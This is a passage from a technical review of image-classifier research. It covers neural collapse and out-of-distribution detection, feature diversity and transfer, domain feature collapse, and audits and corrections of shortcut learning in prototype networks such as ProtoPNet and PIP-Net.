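where $P$ projects onto those directions. A vector with length 3 along them and 1 outside them scores 0.95, and one with the lengths reversed scores 0.32. A perpendicular mean does not guarantee that each unfamiliar image is perpendicular too. Two vectors, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, have a mean perpendicular to $(1,0)$, though each is only 45 degrees from that axis.

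More recent work suggests that tighter class clusters can hurt OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, which pulls features toward their class centers, made detection worse. The paper's own detector scales features to length one, which also encourages early collapse, and measures distances at several scales of the network. Two methods that tighten clusters can therefore affect detection differently. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates features in the few directions that separate the classes, which leaves the network unable to detect simple geometric structures in unfamiliar images.

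Researchers disagree about what an earlier study by Haas and colleagues shows. Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that length normalization improves detection by inducing collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to collapse harm detection and that normalization partly reverses this harm.

### Corrupted images and new classes

The strength of feature learning can affect generalization under two kinds of shift in opposite directions. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 while varying a scale factor. At low values, training barely changes the internal features and mainly adjusts the final layer (lazy learning). At high values, it changes the internal features substantially (rich learning).

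Richer learning improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions such as noise and blur. Both sets have the same ten classes as the training data. A linear probe trained on the frozen features to classify CIFAR-100 became more accurate as the scale factor rose to about 0.1, but its accuracy fell sharply near 1. The features learned at a scale factor near 1 therefore still worked well for corrupted images of the training classes but not for new classes.

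To explain the fall, Chou and colleagues measured the cloud of features that each CIFAR-100 class forms. They summarize how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds by a capacity,

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D},$$

where $R$ is the radius of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin and $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which it varies. With $D=10$, increasing $R$ from 1 to 2 lowers the capacity from 0.2 to 0.125. In VGG-11, the clouds of the new classes grew wider in the extreme regime, and their centers became more aligned with the directions in which other clouds varied. In ResNet-18, the number of directions increased instead.

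The scale factor in this experiment affects learning throughout the network, not just clustering, and richer learning does not always tighten clusters. In small two-layer networks, the richest learning reduced the number of directions but increased the radius. The results are therefore evidence that features can become too specialized to the training classes, but not that low NC1 causes this.

### Features that one training run discards

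A network could transfer poorly because it never learned the features that a later task needs, or because it learned and then lost them. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep a feature that adds nothing to accuracy on the training task.

If either the bill or the wings are enough to identify every bird in a dataset, one training run might keep only the bill and another only the wings. Both networks would classify every bird in that dataset correctly, so combining their features would not improve accuracy there. But if a new task includes two species with identical bills, only the wing features would help distinguish them. Zhang and Bottou prove more generally that if two representations both reach the lowest possible error on the training distribution, a linear classifier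 gains nothing on that distribution from combining them, but this result does not carry over to a new distribution.

The first experiment tested the effect of weight decay. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 94.9% accuracy with weight decay and 91.4% without it. Probes for CIFAR-100 on the same features reached 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered probe accuracy by about three points.

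Next they trained several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and joined their features. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs.

| Source of the features | Parameters, millions | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
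| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

The four separate networks had about the same accuracy as the wide network on ImageNet, but scored eight points higher on iNaturalist with a quarter of the parameters, so size does not explain the gain. The networks also need to be trained separately, because joint training produced a model that relied mostly on one of the four.

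Another test suggests that networks learn some useful features and later lose them during training. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots during a single run with a high learning rate and joined their features. On new classes with only one or five training examples each, the joined features did about as well as features from five separate runs and much better than those from the best single snapshot.

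Richer features can also help when the classes stay the same. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue scans from different hospitals, a classifier trained on features from one ordinary network scored 66.6% at a new hospital, while one trained on features from 20 networks scored 76.5%. The standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5. VREx, an invariance penalty, gave no further improvement with the features from 20 networks.

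Networks trained from different random seeds may still all learn the same shortcut. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but an ordinary network used only the digit. Yunis trained the network repeatedly and, after each round, blocked the three strongest directions in each layer's weights so that the next round could not reuse them.

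In the first rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every prediction wrong, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error above 60%, so the network had begun to rely on them. Unlike the transfer experiments, these swaps provide direct evidence of which features the network relies on. However, blocking the simpler feature also increased the error on ordinary test images. The method also favors whatever features the network has not yet used, so it would make the network less robust if the vehicle were the spurious feature.

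Blocking directions no longer helped much on larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and tested probes on CIFAR-100. Ten ordinary networks together reached 29.8% accuracy and ten trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%, while a single wide network with more parameters than all ten combined reached 25.1%. The networks trained with blocked directions had apparently learned much the same features as earlier networks, but in different directions. Yunis therefore penalized each network when it represented the same pairs of images as similar that earlier networks had, which raised accuracy to 35.7%.

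The gain did not extend to language models. Groups of small Transformers trained on children's stories predicted simple Wikipedia articles better than one larger model, but none of the added diversity methods clearly did better than using different random seeds alone. The similarity penalty changed the models' internal features, but their training gradients stayed similar, which suggests that they still made similar predictions.

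### Training on a single domain

Discarding a feature can affect out-of-distribution detection as well as transfer. *Domain Feature Collapse* examines networks trained on a single domain, such as tissue scans or satellite photographs. When every training image is a tissue scan, the features that identify an image as a tissue scan do not help distinguish the classes. A network can discard these features without doing worse in training, but it may later accept a handwritten digit as tissue.

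The theorem splits the input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$ and assumes that they are independent. It also assumes that every training image comes from the same domain and that the representation $z$ is a minimal sufficient statistic, the ideal result of information bottleneck training. Under these assumptions, $I(x_d;z)=0$, so $z$ contains no information about the domain features. A further argument shows that, under partial compression, no detector that uses $z$ can reliably separate one domain from another if $z$ contains little information about the domain.

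A representation can contain no domain information in training and still reveal a new domain later. Suppose $x_d$ is always 0 in training and the network outputs $x_y+x_d$. On the training images this output equals $x_y$, which satisfies the theorem, but an image with $x_d=100$ would produce an output far outside the training range. The theorem therefore shows that training does not reward keeping domain information, but it does not guarantee that the output will be unaffected by the domain of unfamiliar images.

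The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue scans, satellite photographs, food and playing cards. For each dataset, the researchers held out a third of the classes to supply unfamiliar images from the same domain. Unfamiliar images from other domains came from sets of digits, textures, everyday objects and chest x-rays. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted, averaged over ten datasets. It excludes the dataset of rock photographs, where outliers distorted the results.

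| Features and detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained DINOv2, nearest neighbors | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbors | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, energy score | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbors | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbors after a domain filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The first two rows give the best evidence for the argument. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on many kinds of images. The nearest-neighbor detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on one domain made this detector better at detecting images of new classes from the same domain but much worse at detecting images from other domains.

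Replacing the energy score with nearest neighbors on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 cut the error on other domains from 41.4% to 25.8%, so the features still contained domain information that the energy score did not capture. For a network trained on colon tissue, the energy score accepted 98.5% of texture images but only 3.1% of chest x-rays. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that its experiments do not measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly.

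The domain filter uses the original DINOv2 features to compare each image with the training set before the image is passed to the fine-tuned network's detector. Its success shows that these features separate the domains well, so the filter is a useful remedy. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because it adds a second network trained on much broader data.

Differences in training data may explain why these results seem to contradict Harun and colleagues, who expect more tightly clustered features to improve detection. They trained on 100 varied ImageNet classes, whereas domain features matter most when all the training images are of one kind. In the DINOv2 comparison, training on the class labels helped with new classes from the same domain and hurt with other domains, which suggests that both effects can occur in the same network. The comparison did not include NC1, so it cannot show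 whether tighter clusters caused either change.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that training on a single domain causes a particularly severe loss of independent directions in the features, which could connect the two accounts. In complete neural collapse, the training features of a three-class network vary in only two directions, and a digit or x-ray whose features fall in the same plane can easily land near one of the class means. A detector designed around neural collapse did not solve the problem in the single-domain tests. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, it accepted 36.1% of images from other domains and 74.5% of images of new classes from the same domain, compared with 38.9% and 61.8% for a detector that used the network's highest class probability.

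## Audits and corrections of prototype networks

ProtoPNet's clustering loss does not measure what the image patches show, and neither does the tightness of class clusters. A prototype of the background can therefore achieve a low clustering loss and then determine a prediction.

### From image patches to a class score

Suppose a ProtoPNet has two prototypes for each of two classes. The waterbird prototypes come from a duck's bill and a patch of lake, and the landbird prototypes from a short beak and a patch of forest. The network receives a photograph of a duck in a forest and turns it into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. For each prototype, it finds the closest of the 49 vectors and converts the squared distance into a similarity. With invented distances and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the similarities are:

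| Prototype | Class | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's bill | Waterbird | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Lake | Waterbird | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Short beak | Landbird | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Forest | Landbird | 0.02 | 3.93 |

While learning its prototypes, ProtoPNet fixes the weight of each similarity at 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for the other classes. The waterbird score is therefore $2.40+0.69-0.5\,(1.10+3.93)\approx 0.6$, and the landbird score is about 3.5, so the network misclassifies the duck as a landbird because of the forest. Without the lake and forest prototypes, the scores would be 1.8 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird.

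The training losses allow a waterbird prototype to represent a lake. One such prototype can keep the clustering loss low for all waterbirds photographed over water, because each image needs only one patch close to one prototype of its class. The separation loss penalizes the lake prototype only when a landbird's photograph also contains water, which is rare in Waterbirds. When a later step moves each prototype onto a real patch from its own class, this one stays on the lake.

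### What the prototypes match

Chen and colleagues found that the patches closest to each prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. But these patches are the most favorable examples. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested each prototype on all the test images of its class, using bird photographs with 15 labeled body parts.

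For each image, the researchers drew a box around the point where the prototype matched best. They called a prototype consistent if the same body part fell inside the box in at least 80% of the images. The stability score is the average share of images in which the box contained the same parts before and after they added random noise. The table gives percentages for ProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier on the same backbone.

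| Backbone | Ordinary accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | Consistent prototypes | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 15.1 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 31.6 | 60.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 21.2 | 58.2 |

Fewer than a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent on any backbone. Huang and colleagues also built a revised network in which 56.5% to 72.0% of prototypes were consistent. Its accuracy was 1.7 to 7.4 points higher than the ordinary classifier's, so making prototypes more consistent need not reduce accuracy. These accuracies were measured on ordinary photographs and don't show how either model performs when the background changes.

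The stability score can also be perfect for a prototype that always matches empty sky, because the prototype's box contains no body parts before or after the noise. The consistency score would detect this failure, but it cannot distinguish a prototype that matches the sky from one that matches different parts of the bird in different images.

Schlinge and colleagues measured background use directly, by comparing the highlighted regions with outlines of the birds. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 backbone. Although they had cropped the photographs around the birds, prototypes still overlapped with the background, most in ProtoPool and least in ProtoPNet. They suggest that backgrounds are useful to networks that share prototypes between classes, such as ProtoPool and PIP-Net, because many classes have similar backgrounds.

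ProtoPNet's pruning step removed about 108 of its 2,000 prototypes, but the prototypes' overlap with the background hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The training setup differed from the original and gave lower accuracy, so pruning may work better on a well-tuned network.

The same study tested the networks on animal photographs from the NICO dataset, with different backgrounds in training and test. Accuracy was 90.0% for ProtoPNet, 89.9% for ProtoPool and 91.4% for PIP-Net. The study didn't include an ordinary classifier for comparison, so these results don't show whether prototypes helped.

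The regions that ProtoPNet highlights can be misleading. To show where a prototype matches, ProtoPNet enlarges a grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that the vector behind each similarity describes only the corresponding part of the photograph. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) calculated each vector's receptive field, the pixels that can affect it. In most of the backbones that earlier work had used, the average receptive field was the whole image. The smallest average, in VGG-19, was about 70% of the image.

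A box around a duck's bill therefore doesn't rule out an influence from the lake. That influence may be small, since the receptive field shows which pixels can affect a vector, not how much each one does. Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive field in their network, PixPNet, and highlight exactly the region that a vector can depend on. Their finding also complicates the consistency score, which relies on enlarged maps. Some prototypes that seem to respond to different features across images may respond to the same one each time, while the map highlights the wrong place.

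### Similarity to a network and to a person

Even a correctly placed box doesn't explain why two patches are similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether ProtoPNet scores patches as similar when they look alike to a person, and whether the patches it scores as similar look alike to a person.

The first experiment added noise too faint for a person to notice, chosen to move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. A prototype of a bird's head could then strongly match a bird's stomach. The experiment tested the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on misleading noise lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage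 points. Such noise is unlikely to occur by chance, so the experiment reveals a weakness in the explanation more than a practical risk.

The second experiment planted a realistic shortcut. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEGs. Compression leaves traces that a person can barely see, but here they indicate which half of the species a bird belongs to. The table shows percent accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same pattern and on uncompressed ones. The last column is for networks trained with random compression, in which each photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed.

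| Backbone | Same pattern as in training | No compression | No compression, random compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

The first two tests use identical photographs of the other 100 species. If the two groups of species have about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by 63 to 72 points. The networks relied heavily on the compression, but their explanations still showed ordinary-looking parts of birds, so nobody could have found this shortcut by looking for a suspicious prototype. Random compression restored the accuracy without changing the prototypes, but a researcher would have to suspect the problem before trying it.

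*Birds look like cars* (2025) reports that prototype networks can still classify birds well when their prototypes come from photographs of cars. One prototype matched black wings to black car doors, and another matched only the color orange. Such simple matches can produce a useful class score, but a person who sees a car door learns little about why the bird belongs to its species.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found problems that were less artificial in a ProtoPNet that classified birds with 75.9% accuracy. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. Two for the red-breasted merganser showed background from the same training photograph. When they rotated a photograph of a grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three closest prototypes was a patch of background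 from a photograph of another species. Participants in their user study did not find many of the prototypes useful.

### Removing a shortcut and keeping it out

Some shortcuts do appear as recognizable prototypes, and a person can then tell the network to avoid them. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed a method for this called ProtoPDebug. It shows a person the training images that each prototype matches best. If the person marks a match as a shortcut, the method cuts out that region and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. It then trains the network further with an extra penalty,

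$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1C\sum_{y=1}^{C}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ f\in F_y}\ \mathrm{sim}(p,f),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$ and $F_y$ its forbidden examples. The penalty depends on the prototype that comes closest to a forbidden example, so moving only some prototypes away from the lake is not enough. A second term can reward prototypes for matching examples that the person wants to keep.

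Unlike deleting a prototype, the penalty stays in place during training and discourages the network from learning the same shortcut again. One marked example can also apply to many images. In IAIA-BL, an older method, people instead outline the relevant pixels in each image.

Bontempelli and colleagues first added colored squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species, using a different color for each, but left the test photographs unchanged. The ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug matched the ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did not, even with outlines for every training photograph. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned another shortcut, the water in the background, which was not among its forbidden examples.

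The next experiment used natural backgrounds and five species for which the background had an especially large effect. The first prototypes included branches and sky. After a person rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype of a chain that also appeared with that species, much as Enouen and Galhotra's concept model replaced deleted backgrounds with "water" and "bamboo". The person accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score on the test set rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation on the bird from 0.68 to 0.88. More than half of the gain in F1 came from one species, and another species got slightly worse.

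The hardest test used chest x-rays from new sources. The network learned to recognize COVID-19 from 250 positive images in one collection and 7,390 negative images in another, so marks and other traces of how the images were made could reveal the diagnosis. On test images from two other collections, repeated corrections raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54.

This is a large improvement under a realistic shift, but the corrected network still performed poorly. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so labeling every image positive would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the positive class. The corrections also gave the network new information about which parts of the images to use. This information helped in the experiment, and prototypes were a convenient way to collect it.

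### PIP-Net on skin and hip images

PIP-Net makes prototypes simpler to delete. Each channel of the backbone's output acts as a prototype, so the network stores no separate prototype vectors. A softmax pushes each patch to activate mainly one prototype. PIP-Net first learns these prototypes without labels, by making two altered views of the same patch activate the same prototype. It then learns a small set of weights that connect prototypes to classes. The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class, and setting its weight to zero removes that evidence.

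Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, used a well-known shortcut in ISIC, a collection of skin photographs. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a colored patch for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers found 43 prototypes that often overlapped with the patches and set their weights to zero. They also pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to break the correlation. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

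| Test photographs | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| All photographs without patches | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Full original test set | 94.1 | 93.5 |

Before deletion, a colored patch made PIP-Net misclassify most of the malignant lesions it had recognized without it. Deletion removed nearly all of this effect. But accuracy on the original test set fell slightly, so a researcher who checked only that accuracy would have rejected the correction.

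Deletion worked much better here than in the linear concept models. Enouen and Galhotra's explanation, that PIP-Net has more left to use after a deletion, may apply here too. For benign photographs with patches, deletion cut the average number of relevant prototypes per image from 13.6 to 2.6, but the remaining ones were nearly always enough. The researchers also had outlines of the patches, which made the prototypes to delete easy to find. They argue that a person could have found them by eye, since the network used only 119 prototypes.

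The same researchers found a naturally occurring shortcut in hip x-rays from a Dutch hospital. Twenty of the 42 fracture prototypes responded only to a particular camera angle. The hospital uses this angle for patients who cannot move, and many of them have a broken hip. After the researchers deleted these prototypes, PIP-Net gave both classes a score of zero for about half of the x-rays taken from that angle.

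Nauta and colleagues conclude that the network had based those diagnoses on the angle alone. This is plausible, especially since the edge of the bed is visible in some of the x-rays. But a prototype that responds only to one angle could also show a fracture as seen from that angle, and deleting it would remove real evidence. They don't report accuracy on these x-rays before and after the deletion, so it is unclear how much useful evidence was lost.

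PIP-Net also does not suit every medical task. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) trained it to detect 14 findings in chest x-rays and got meaningful predictions for only two, even on ordinary test data without distribution shift.

### Prototype similarity and unfamiliar images

A network that scores images by their similarity to prototypes can use low similarity to recognize unfamiliar images. ProtoPNet's similarity score approaches zero as the distance from a prototype grows. In PIP-Net, all class scores are zero if the network finds no relevant prototypes in an image, which Nauta and colleagues describe as abstaining on out-of-distribution input.

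A score of zero does not always mean that an input is OOD. The hip x-rays that PIP-Net could no longer classify were of a familiar kind and belonged to its training classes. PIP-Net abstained, which is safer than guessing, because the researchers had removed the prototypes it relied on to classify them.

Low similarity can also result from a harmless change. In the JPEG experiment, similarities dropped sharply when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from photographs of known species. A detector with a fixed threshold might reject such photographs as unfamiliar. A network that has learned the background can make the opposite mistake. An unknown bird on a familiar lake would match the lake prototype closely, so the network might accept it and label it confidently.

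Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe a preliminary use of prototypes for OOD detection in a real-world task. They argue that detecting new kinds of images requires explaining the whole model, not just single predictions. Prototypes can show which features the model uses, but how well they support detection depends on whether those features belong to the familiar objects or their surroundings. The clustering loss might also affect detection by tightening the class clusters, and evidence on neural collapse suggests that this could help or hurt.

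### Preventing shortcuts or revealing them

Prototypes could make a network rely less on shortcuts, or they could only reveal the shortcuts so that people can remove them. Testing the first possibility requires a prototype classifier and an ordinary one with the same backbone, trained on the same data and tested under shift. Such comparisons appear to be rare. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Enouen and Galhotra's study was about 12 points higher than that of Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network. But training details alone changed the ordinary network's accuracy by much more than that, so the difference could easily have another cause.

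*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained an ordinary network, froze its features and replaced its last layer with a group of prototype classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class and predicts from the distances between these prototypes and the vector for the whole image. Across nine datasets, including Waterbirds, the group often had higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods.

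This method penalizes the inner product of two prototypes of the same class. The penalty discourages them from pointing in the same direction, so they can represent different groups of images. On Waterbirds, some landbird prototypes were closest to birds on land and others to birds over water. A landbird over water can then match a prototype of its own class, even though the prototypes still contain background information. This works only if some training images break the usual pairing of class and background. In TravelingBirds, every species has a single kind of background in training, so there would be no group of exceptions to represent.

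Because the backbone is frozen, the gain cannot come from better features. It could come from the prototypes, but To and colleagues also trained each classifier on a different class-balanced sample of held-out images and averaged the predictions, which could also explain the gain. Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown how much refitting the last layer can help. A comparison with an ensemble of linear classifiers trained on the same samples, with a similar penalty, would isolate the effect of the prototypes.

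*SpurAudio* (2026) suggests that a new last layer may not be enough, because the background is present in the features before a prototype layer compares them. This benchmark tests whether networks can learn new classes of sound from a few recordings when the background noise is misleading. It compares prototype and ordinary classifiers on the same backbones. When the ordinary classifiers used features from only the first stage of the network, their accuracy was 0.1 to 8.2 points lower on recordings with shifted backgrounds.

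Experiments with planted shortcuts give the first claim little support. Before any correction, prototype networks relied on JPEG compression, colored squares and calibration patches, sometimes so heavily that they failed on most of the affected images. A prototype layer therefore doesn't reliably protect against shortcuts. These results don't show that prototypes made the problem worse, since an ordinary network might have failed just as badly.

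The second claim has better support, but only for shortcuts that are confined to a patch of the image and that a person can recognize. Squares, branches and calibration patches meet both conditions, and removing them improved accuracy on data where they no longer correlated with the class. JPEG compression is not confined to a patch, and a person can't recognize it. A lake that influences the vector for a duck's bill may also stay hidden, because the highlighted patch shows only the bill.

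Researchers can also find visible shortcuts without prototypes. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* tested an ordinary skin classifier by pasting colored patches into photographs and by painting over existing patches with artificial skin. Such edits can reveal reliance on a shortcut in any network, but someone has to suspect the shortcut and know what to edit. The hip x-rays are therefore the strongest evidence for using prototypes, because the researchers noticed the camera angle by looking through the network's learned prototypes.
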